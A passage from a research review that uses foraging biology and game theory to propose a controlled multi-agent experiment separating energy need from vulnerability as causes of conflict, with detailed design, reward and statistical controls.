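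With the drive-reduction reward, however, this change may matter less than it appears to. A removed agent earns no further reward, but neither does an agent stuck at −1 with no food, because its drive no longer changes. A removed agent therefore loses only its chance to recover, and by the identity derived earlier, that chance is worth at most the agent's drive at the limit. On the grid, the drive there is 1 and the reward scale is 100, so the agent loses at most 100 points, which is worth about 3.5 to an agent at its setpoint. A designer who wants removal to matter more has to add a penalty for it or a reward for staying alive.

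Another way to vary vulnerability is to change the probability of accidents in the open field. Raising it would make sudden helplessness more common without changing how fast either agent uses energy or how much a meal restores. More accidents would still increase the demand for food somewhat, because an injured agent has to make up the energy it lost.

### When hunger makes feeding harder

In Yoshida and Man's definition of vulnerability, a low energy reserve makes feeding harder. This feedback limits how cleanly an experimenter can separate the need for energy from the harm of running out.

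Suppose a trip to the food and back takes 10 steps, and an agent moves at half speed when its reserve is less than half full. With c = 0.003 and g = 0.1, a normal trip uses 0.03 units and leaves a net gain of 0.07. A slow trip takes 20 steps and leaves a net gain of 0.04, so a hungry agent still recovers, but more slowly.

If the experimenter doubles c, and also doubles B to keep the time to empty at 333 steps, a normal trip gains 0.04 units, but a slow one uses 0.12 and loses 0.02. An agent that falls below half its reserve can then no longer recover without help. The same reduction in speed that was a nuisance before is now eventually fatal, even though the experimenter kept the exposure and the rule about speed constant.

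A related problem arises in the field, where an agent that starts at its setpoint and gets no food can move for 700 steps and then has 300 more in which a partner might save it. Its usable reserve is therefore 0.7 units if it lives alone and 1 unit if its partner is reliable. The agent's exposure to the harm of running out thus depends on how often its partner helps, which is also what the experiment is meant to measure.

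Behaviour can change the need as well. Sanyal's agents use extra energy when they move or touch a hazard, so two agents with the same settings can need different amounts of food. Doubling basal energy use doesn't double the total need of an agent that walks most of the time. In such a world, experimenters have to calculate the need by measuring the energy agents use, instead of relying on the settings alone.

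The need for energy and the harm of running out can be separated most cleanly when an agent keeps all its abilities until it reaches the limit, as on the grid. But such an agent lacks the feedback that Yoshida and Man consider essential to a vulnerable body. An experiment could use the grid-like body to estimate the effect of each, then add the feedback to see how much those effects change.

### A bird that needs ten units by dusk

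Research on foraging animals suggests that whether need and reserve affect behaviour in the same way depends on when an animal can starve. Much of this work concerns "risk-sensitive" choices, where risk means variability in the amount of food, not physical danger.

McNamara and Houston (1992), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, review a model that Stephens published in 1981. A small bird feeds during a winter day and can't feed at night. It survives if its reserve at dusk exceeds a fixed requirement. In the morning it chooses between two food sources with the same average yield, one steadier than the other, and it can't switch later. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, write its chance of survival as

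P = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where R is the requirement, μ the expected reserve at dusk, σ the standard deviation of that reserve, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the bird has 4 units, needs 10, and can expect 5 from either source. The standard deviation is 1 for the steady source and 3 for the variable one. The bird's expected reserve at dusk is 9, one unit short of what it needs. Its chance of survival is about 16 per cent with the steady source and 37 per cent with the variable one. The table gives the chances for other starting reserves.

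| Starting reserve | Expected at dusk | Survival, steady source | Survival, variable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Under 0.1% | 9% |
| 4 | 9 | 16% | 37% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 11 | 84% | 63% |
| 9 | 14 | Over 99.9% | 91% |

Under the energy-budget rule, a bird that expects to meet its energy requirement should choose the steady food source, and one that expects to fall short should choose the variable one. The choice matters less when the bird is far above or below its requirement, and Lim and colleagues argue that evolution would then put little pressure on the bird to choose correctly.

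Artificial agents usually choose again at every step. McNamara and Houston describe a version in which the bird can switch sources during the day. It should gamble while its current reserve plus its expected gain is below the requirement, and play safe once the sum is above it. Switching raises the chance of survival from 50 to 75 per cent for the bird that starts with 5 units. In the same model, it raises the chance from 37 to about 55 per cent for the bird that starts with 4.

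In Stephens's model, survival depends only on the gap between the bird's reserve and its requirement, so taking 2 units from the reserve has the same effect as raising the requirement by 2. An experiment with a single deadline therefore can't use the choice of food source to distinguish a greater need from a smaller reserve.

### Starving at any moment

*A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) warns against assuming that an animal with low reserves should always take risks. Most of the simulated agents in earlier sections can die at any step, which can make avoiding risk the better choice even when reserves are low.

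McNamara and Houston describe an animal that uses 1 unit of energy and finds 0, 1 or 2 units of food on each step. Its reserve falls by one unit with probability q and rises by one with probability p. The animal can store any amount of energy, but dies if its reserve reaches zero. If p is greater than q, an animal with a reserve of x will eventually starve with probability (q/p)^x.

A steady source with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1 and a variable one with p = 0.5 and q = 0.4 both give the animal an average net gain of 0.1 units per step. With a reserve of 3, the chance of starvation is 12.5 per cent with the steady source and 51 per cent with the variable one. The steady source is safer at every level of reserve, including when the animal is one bad step from death.

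Need and reserve have different roles in this model. The reserve is the exponent in the formula for the chance of starvation, so doubling it from 3 to 6 cuts that chance to 1.6 per cent with the steady source. The need helps determine whether the animal gains or loses energy on average. If greater spending makes losses at least as likely as gains, starvation is certain in the long run, and a larger reserve only delays it. The one-day model can't represent this distinction between need and exposure.

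Interruptions to the food supply complicate the result. McNamara and Houston report a 1985 example by Barnard and colleagues in which bad weather or a predator could prevent feeding for some time. The best policy was to avoid risk when reserves were very low, take risks at intermediate levels and avoid risk again at high ones. At very low reserves, the animal could starve even without an interruption. Slightly above that level, the main danger was an interruption that outlasted the reserve, so it was worth taking risks to build a large enough reserve.

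A capacity limit also matters because an agent with a small reserve can never store enough energy for lasting safety. The formula is therefore a guide to how an agent might escape immediate starvation, but it does not predict how long the agent will survive on Yoshida and Man's grid.

### Fighting as a gamble

A fight over food is often a gamble in the same sense. Suppose two agents with 4 units each meet over a meal of 10, and each needs 10 units by dusk. If they share the meal equally, each ends with 9 and both die. If they fight and the winner takes everything, the winner ends with 14 and survives. Each is therefore better off fighting if it has some chance of winning, even if fighting uses 3 of its units.

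If both agents start with 6 units, sharing brings each to 11 and both survive. Neither has a reason to fight, because food beyond the requirement is worth nothing and the loser would die. Raising the requirement to 12 or taking 2 units from each agent would make them fight too.

The calculation is different for agents that can starve at any time but can meet their needs by sharing. If fighting offers the same average intake as sharing, the hungriest agent is the most likely to starve after a run of defeats, so it should prefer to share. Once the scarcity ratio falls below 1, equal shares no longer keep both agents alive, and fighting may be the only way for one of them to survive for long. Hunger could therefore make agents more cautious when food is sufficient and more aggressive when it isn't, even if their reserves are equally low.

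Fighting also changes average intake, because an opponent may give way. Biologists study this with the hawk-dove game, in which an animal either fights for a resource (Hawk) or avoids a fight (Dove). In the standard version, the resource is worth V and losing a fight does harm C. If C is greater than V, the population is stable when animals play Hawk with probability V/C. For example, if V is 2 and C is 6, they play Hawk a third of the time.

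The dynamic version of the game adds an energy reserve and the time of day. Each animal's strategy minimises its chance of dying during a period without reproduction, so food is valuable for its effect on survival. At the stable solution, an animal plays Hawk when its reserve is below a threshold that depends on the time of day, and plays Dove otherwise. Any single animal that departs from this rule is less likely to survive. A hungry Hawk that meets a well-fed Dove gets the food without a fight, which helps explain why a low reserve can favour aggression here, even though it can favour caution when an animal chooses between food sources.

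A higher proportion of animals play Hawk when food becomes less reliable or animals use more energy. Using more energy both increases need and empties a reserve of fixed size sooner, so the result doesn't show whether greater need or the greater risk of running out leads to more fighting. Repeating the calculation with reserve capacity raised in proportion to energy use would begin to separate the two.

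Other animals' behaviour matters too. *The Hawk-Dove game as an average-cost problem* (McNamara et al., 1991) considers animals that compete for a sequence of food items, with costs that depend on how aggressive the rest of the population is. If an experimenter increases every agent's need, each agent faces hungrier opponents as well as its own greater hunger. Increasing only one agent's need would show the effect of its own hunger more clearly.

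### What hungry animals do

Early experiments supported the energy-budget rule. In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) varied how long small birds went without food and how fast they could then feed. Birds that were gaining more energy than they needed for the next 24 hours preferred a constant reward to a variable one with the same average.

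Later evidence is much weaker. Houston and Rosenström cite a review in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch between safe and variable food when the energy budget changed. They also cite studies in which monkeys and humans tended to leave a variable option after a bad result. Under the repeated-choice version of the rule, an animal that gambles because it is short of energy should never do this, since a bad result makes the shortage worse.

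Lim and colleagues reply that many of the failures involved larger species, which are unlikely to die from one bad day. If the choice hardly affects survival, selection for the predicted behaviour is weak. This is plausible, but it makes the rule hard to refute, because nearly any choice is compatible with weak selection. Experiments with artificial agents could avoid this problem, because the experimenter can calculate how much each choice affects survival and test agents where the difference is large.

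Evidence on fighting is mixed as well. Edmunds, Wigby and Perry (2021), in *‘Hangry’ Drosophila*, put 265 pairs of male fruit flies in vials with a small patch of food. Males that had gone without food for at least 48 hours were more aggressive than well-fed ones, even though they weighed less. They also spent more time on the food, and pairs that spent more time there tended to fight more, so part of the increase may come from the males being more likely to meet there. Male flies also fight on food patches for access to females, so they weren't necessarily fighting only over food.

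None of the flies died, even after five or six days without food, so hunger can increase fighting well before death is close. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that hungry males valued the food more, but they also mention a "desperado" effect, in which an animal in poor condition fights even though it is likely to lose, because it has nothing to gain by holding back. The agents with 4 units in the example above are in this position.

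Other studies found the opposite. In *Aggressive behaviours, food deprivation and the foraging gene* (2017), fruit flies made fewer wing threats and fenced less after 24 hours without food. Edmunds and colleagues found a clear increase in aggression only after at least 48 hours, so the length of deprivation may explain part of the difference. In *Divergent Evolution of Male Aggressive Behaviour*, fish from two populations of *Poecilia mexicana* fought less after a week of starvation.

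*Need-based prioritization of behavior* (2019) reports that animals became less inclined to attack intruders as their need for calories grew, and suggests that they may have been saving energy. It also notes that in many species, aggression increases around food that can run out. An intruder differs from a rival at a food patch because driving it away may bring no food.

Hunger makes food more valuable to an animal, but it can also leave the animal weaker and with less energy for a fight. Either effect can dominate, depending on the species, the length of deprivation and what the winner gets. Food deprivation produces both effects at once. It lowers the animal's current reserve without changing its normal rate of need or its capacity.

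A simulation can separate the effect of hunger on an agent's motive to fight from its effect on the agent's strength. An experimenter could let agents fight over food at several levels of energy reserve, first with attacks of constant strength and then with attacks that weaken as the reserve falls. If hungry agents fight more in the first version and less in the second, the loss of strength would explain the difference. An environment in which a starving agent hits as hard as a full one leaves out one of the main reasons a hungry animal might avoid a fight.

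## What would an experiment have to hold constant?

To find out whether need or vulnerability causes conflict, an experimenter would have to vary one while holding constant the other, the food shortage, the amount of training and the chances to fight. The agents would also need to be able to both share and attack. None of the main studies meets all these conditions.

| Study | Changed on purpose | Changed along with it | Could agents share? | Could they attack? |
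|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple game, Leibo and colleagues | Apple supply, time out after a hit | Total reward on offer, time both players are in the game | No | Yes |
| Gathering, Zheng and colleagues | No comparison reported | – | No way described | Yes |
| Survivor, Khan and colleagues | Number of agents | Food per agent, crowding | No | Yes |
| Neural MMO, Suarez and colleagues | Number of agents and of separate populations | Food per agent, crowding | No | Yes |
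| Predators, Ritz and colleagues | Starting prey, initial survival time | Time in which to learn to hunt | Only a joint catch | Yes, by stunning |
| Campfire, Garbus and Pollack | Night penalty, mix of foods | Time for gathering | Yes | No |
| Food passing, Yoshida and Man | Whether the partner's need is visible or coupled | Amount of reward at stake | Yes | No |
| Corridor, Sanyal | Coupling weight, metabolic load | Load changes energy use and the gain from food together | Yes | No |
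| Energy economy, Hansen and colleagues | Goal, number of jobs, token price and other rules | Fewer jobs mean less choice; cheaper tokens mean less need | Yes | In one variant, by sabotage |
| Two-agent test, Masumori and Ikegami | Model, one sentence of the prompt | Nothing obvious | Yes | Yes |
| DECIDE-SIM, Mohammadi and Yavari | Starting power, wording of the prompt | Size of the shared battery, crisis warnings | Yes | Only people outside the group |

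The two-agent test gave agents both options throughout, but at only one energy level. When researchers varied energy or food, something else usually changed too. Coupling agents' drives also changes how much reward an agent can gain or lose. On Yoshida and Man's grid, an agent's own drive can reach 1, and adding half of its partner's raises the maximum to 1.5.

### Sixteen groups of agents

The following design is an untested illustration with round numbers. Two agents live on a 9-by-9 grid, and each uses 1 unit of energy per step. Meals appear on random squares. An agent can carry one meal at a time and either eat it or pass it to a neighbour. An attack freezes a neighbour for five steps and makes it drop any meal it is carrying. Passing and attacking take one step each and use no extra energy, because a fixed amount would be a larger share of a small meal than of a large one.

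| Factor | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Meals needed | One every 40 steps (a meal restores 40 units) | One every 20 steps (a meal restores 20 units) |
| Exposure | 400 steps until empty (the reserve holds 400 units) | 200 steps until empty (the reserve holds 200 units) |
| Consequence of running out | Energy stays at 0 and the agent carries on | The program removes the agent |
| Coupling weight | 0 | 0.5 |

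Combining the levels in every possible way gives 16 groups. This factorial design can show whether a small reserve matters more when running out is fatal, which Hansen and colleagues couldn't test because they changed one rule at a time. Every run also contributes to all four comparisons.

For an agent with energy E and a reserve of size B, the drive is

D = ((B − E)/B)².

At each step, the agent's reward is the fall in its own drive, plus w times the fall in its partner's drive, plus 0.002 points for still being in the world. The discount factor is 0.998, which gives a planning horizon of 500 steps, so the points for staying in the world indefinitely add up to 1, the same as the reward for refilling an empty reserve. In groups where agents continue at zero energy, they get these points whatever they do. The points therefore affect choices only in groups where agents are removed when they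 run out of energy, so all 16 groups can use the same reward formula.

### What each control rules out

The food supply has to grow in proportion to the agents' need, so that any extra fighting can't come from a worse shortage. A 40-unit meal appears every 25 steps on average, or a 20-unit meal every 12.5 steps. Both schedules supply 1.6 units per step, and the two agents together use 2, so the scarcity ratio (supply divided by use) is 0.8. To give each of the 630 agents as much food as each of the 230 had, Khan and colleagues would have needed about 438 pieces instead of 160. They would also have needed a larger grid to keep the crowding the same.

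Dividing the deficit by the reserve size, B, stops a larger reserve from giving hunger more weight relative to the points for staying alive. Yoshida and Man's learning algorithm, PPO, already rescaled its estimates of how good each action was, so a uniform change in reward size probably affects it little, but rescaling can't correct a change in the balance between hunger and other rewards. Even with a normalised drive, the same meal is more rewarding to an agent with a smaller reserve, because it fills more of that reserve. For a half-full agent, a 40-unit meal lowers the drive by 0.09 if the reserve holds 400 units and by 0.16 if it holds 200.

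Coupled agents still have more reward at stake than uncoupled ones. To test whether this matters, the experimenter could couple some agents to an agent in a different copy of the world, whose need they can't affect. This control serves the same purpose as Sanyal's shuffled partner signal.

A dummy variable tests whether agents must be hungry to fight. In four extra groups, one for each combination of meal and reserve size, agents observe a number that falls by 1 each step and rises when they eat but doesn't affect their reward or survival. They earn fixed points per meal, equal to the average reward per meal in the matching group with a real need. If they fight as much as the agents in that group, competition for rewarding food is enough to explain the fighting.

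The same control would suit language-model agents, which might respond to any falling number in a prompt. Masumori and Ikegami's prompt already includes the agent's age in steps, which is close to a dummy variable because it rises without affecting anything in the rules, but they didn't vary it.

When one agent is removed, the episode must continue for the other, unlike in Yoshida and Man's worlds, where it ends for both. Sanyal let the episode continue, but in a world with competition the survivor would then have the whole food supply to itself, which would reward it for starving its rival. Neural MMO adds a new agent at each tick while the world is below its population limit. The illustration uses a similar rule, immediately giving a removed agent's learner a new body on a random square with a half-full reserve.

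When needs are coupled, replacing a dead agent can reward its surviving partner for the death. The dead agent's drive was 1 and the newcomer's is 0.25, so at w = 0.5 the survivor would gain 0.375 points from the drop. The program has to exclude this drop from the reward.

Replacement also helps to equalise training, because both learners are always in the world and collect the same number of steps. If every agent instead trained for 1,000 lives, one that usually starved after 200 steps would get 200,000 steps of practice, while one that lasted 2,000 steps would get 2 million. Suarez and colleagues' experiments have this drawback, because they trained each population for a fixed number of lives. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed number of episodes can give some agents far more experience than others, and their own example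 uses a fixed number of steps.

Episode time limits also need care. Patterson and colleagues show that in one standard task, a short limit made an algorithm look better and more consistent than it was. In the illustration, an unfed body that starts half full lasts 200 steps with the larger reserve and 100 with the smaller, so a limit of 150 steps would hide starvation only in the groups with the larger reserve. A limit of 10,000 steps would avoid this if the learning algorithm treats reaching the limit as an interruption, not a death.

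### Hungrier agents have less spare time

Scaling can't remove the extra time a needier agent spends on feeding. Suppose finding, fetching and eating a meal takes 10 steps. If the two agents divide the food equally, each eats 20 large meals or 40 small ones in 1,000 steps. Feeding takes 200 steps with large meals, which leaves 800 for anything else, and 400 steps with small meals, which leaves 600.

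Now suppose that each agent attacks once every 50 spare steps, whatever its need. The agent with the lower need attacks 16 times and the one with the higher need 12 times, so greater need seems to make agents more peaceful. If each agent instead attacks on one in ten of its trips for food, the one with the lower need attacks twice and the other four times, so greater need seems to make agents more violent. Need does not affect an agent's readiness to attack in either case.

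Halving the distances would restore the spare time, but it would also bring the agents closer together, so they would meet more often.

Results from Hansen and colleagues show that the number of clashes can depend heavily on how many chances agents have to clash. When they removed the extra charge for large models, clashes over jobs rose from 12.8 to 19.2 per run with the own-energy goal. They point out that all five agents now stayed active and had more chances to clash, and suggest that agents with energy to spare had less reason to avoid clashes. Their figures can be used to calculate a rate of about 12 clashes per hundred job attempts before the change and 13 after it, so more attempts explain most of the increase. With the group goal, the rate still rose from about 9 to 13, so the agents may also have coordinated less.

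In the grid world, the equivalent measure is attacks per encounter. An encounter begins when two agents come within range and ends when they separate. It helps to separately count encounters in which one agent is carrying a meal, because these have food at stake. For sharing, the measure is the number of passes divided by the number of steps in which an agent holds a meal next to a hungry partner.

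These rates can also be misleading when agents learn to avoid each other, because the few encounters that remain may be unusual. For example, both agents may be starving. The experimenter should therefore also report how often agents meet and how long they stay in range.

A staged test avoids the problem of unequal time. After training, the experimenter turns off learning, puts two agents side by side with their energy reserves at the same percentage, gives one of them a meal, and records what each does over the next few steps. Repeating this at several energy levels would show how each agent's hunger affects its choice. Differences in training remain, since an agent that met its partner more often had more practice at fighting.

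### Enough runs to find the violent ones

Training involves chance, so two agents trained twice under identical rules may behave differently each time. Researchers therefore repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, and count each seed as one observation. Watching the same trained pair for a thousand episodes measures that pair more precisely but gives little evidence about what another pair would have learned.

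*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. It recommends 10 training runs as a default, with 32 test episodes at each regular evaluation during training.

Ten runs would be too few if violence is rare but severe. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that performed very badly in about 5 per cent of runs. There was about a 60 per cent chance that ten runs would include none of these, which would make the average look too good. If one pair in twenty learned to fight constantly, the chance of seeing no such pair would be about 8 per cent with 50 runs and less than 1 per cent with 100.

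Published advice on the number of seeds differs, partly because the algorithms and tasks differ. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in the case they examined. These intervals estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, reports that bootstrap intervals were untrustworthy in its tests with fewer than 100 seeds per combination of algorithm and environment.

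Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how the number of seeds relates to the risk of a wrong conclusion. In the illustration, 50 seeds per group would mean 800 runs, not counting the dummy groups, and each factor would divide these into halves of 400. By the usual formula, a comparison of the halves would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A test of whether one factor changes the effect of another could detect only differences about twice as large. Using 100 seeds per group would mean 1,600 runs, which may be feasible on a small grid. Yoshida and Man trained for only a million steps per run on their grid, compared with 20 million in the open field.

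Using the same seeds for every variant can make comparisons more precise. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds, started all variants from the same random number generator state for each seed, and compared them seed by seed. In a multi-agent world, food placement should have its own random number generator, because otherwise one different move early on could change where all later food appears.

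The same paper uses Wilson intervals for the proportion of runs with a given outcome, which remain informative even when the outcome never occurs. If none of 50 pairs becomes violent, the 95 per cent interval for the true proportion runs from 0 to 7.1 per cent, so a rate of one in twenty is still possible. With no attacks in six trials, probably the number of trials GPT-4.1 had in Masumori and Ikegami's test, the interval extends to 39 per cent.

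Some standard ways of summarising results would hide conflict. To combine results across tasks, Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Applied to the runs of a single group, it would discard the violent 5 per cent. They also recommend testing the best policy found during training. This makes sense when all the agents share one reward, but when their interests differ, the best policy for one agent may be the worst for its partner. They say that their protocol covers only cooperative settings. For a study of conflict, it would be better to test the policies at the end of training and report the result of every run.

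### One network or two

Each agent in the illustration should have its own network and learn only from its own experience. If the agents shared a network, as in Yoshida and Man's open field, one could not become a habitual attacker while the other learned to give way. Suarez and colleagues observe that agents can't out-compete others that share their weights. They would have preferred one network per agent, but the training needed grows with the number of networks, so they shared each one among up to 16 agents. With only two agents, training separate networks is feasible.

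Separate learners can adapt closely to each other, so an agent's behaviour may reflect its particular partner. Suarez and colleagues warn that average lifetimes aren't comparable across their experiments, because survival depends on the number and competence of other agents. They therefore tested agents from different experiments in one world. In the illustration, agents from all 16 groups could face the same two scripted partners, one that never attacks and one that attacks whenever it can. This would also distinguish the effect of an agent's own need from the effect of living with a needier rival.

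### Which result would answer the question?

Greater need would count as a cause of conflict if, at both reserve sizes, agents that eat 20-unit meals attacked more per encounter over food than agents that eat 40-unit meals. The difference would have to be larger than in the dummy groups. Smaller meals appear more often, and each is worth less, which alone might make needier agents fight less over it. The dummy agents face the same changes, so comparing the two differences helps isolate the effect of need.

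Vulnerability would count as a cause of attacks if agents attacked more when running out of energy meant removal than when they could carry on at zero. A higher attack rate with the smaller reserve would be weaker evidence, because the drive also rises faster when the reserve is small, so agents might be reacting to hunger and not to the danger of running out. Danger would be the better explanation if the smaller reserve increased attacks mainly in the groups where running out means removal.

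Neither would count as a cause if attacks rose only because agents met more often, or if the dummy groups showed the same pattern. A statistically nonsignificant difference would not be enough to rule out an effect. The experimenter should decide beforehand what range of differences is too small to matter, for example up to 2 attacks per 100 encounters in either direction, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it.

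If no group attacks, the reason might be that the learners never discovered what attacking can do. An extra group should therefore play under conditions known to produce fighting, such as scarce food worth fixed points and an attack that freezes its victim for much longer. If that group doesn't fight either, the lack of fighting in the other groups isn't evidence about the effects of need or vulnerability.

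These results would apply only to a scarcity ratio of 0.8, at which the agents can't both stay fed. Hunger may make agents more cautious when there is enough for everyone, so the whole experiment should be repeated at a ratio of 1.2, with a 40-unit meal about every 17 steps or a 20-unit meal about every 8. If greater need increased attacks at 0.8 and reduced them at 1.2, its effect would depend on whether sharing could keep both agents alive.
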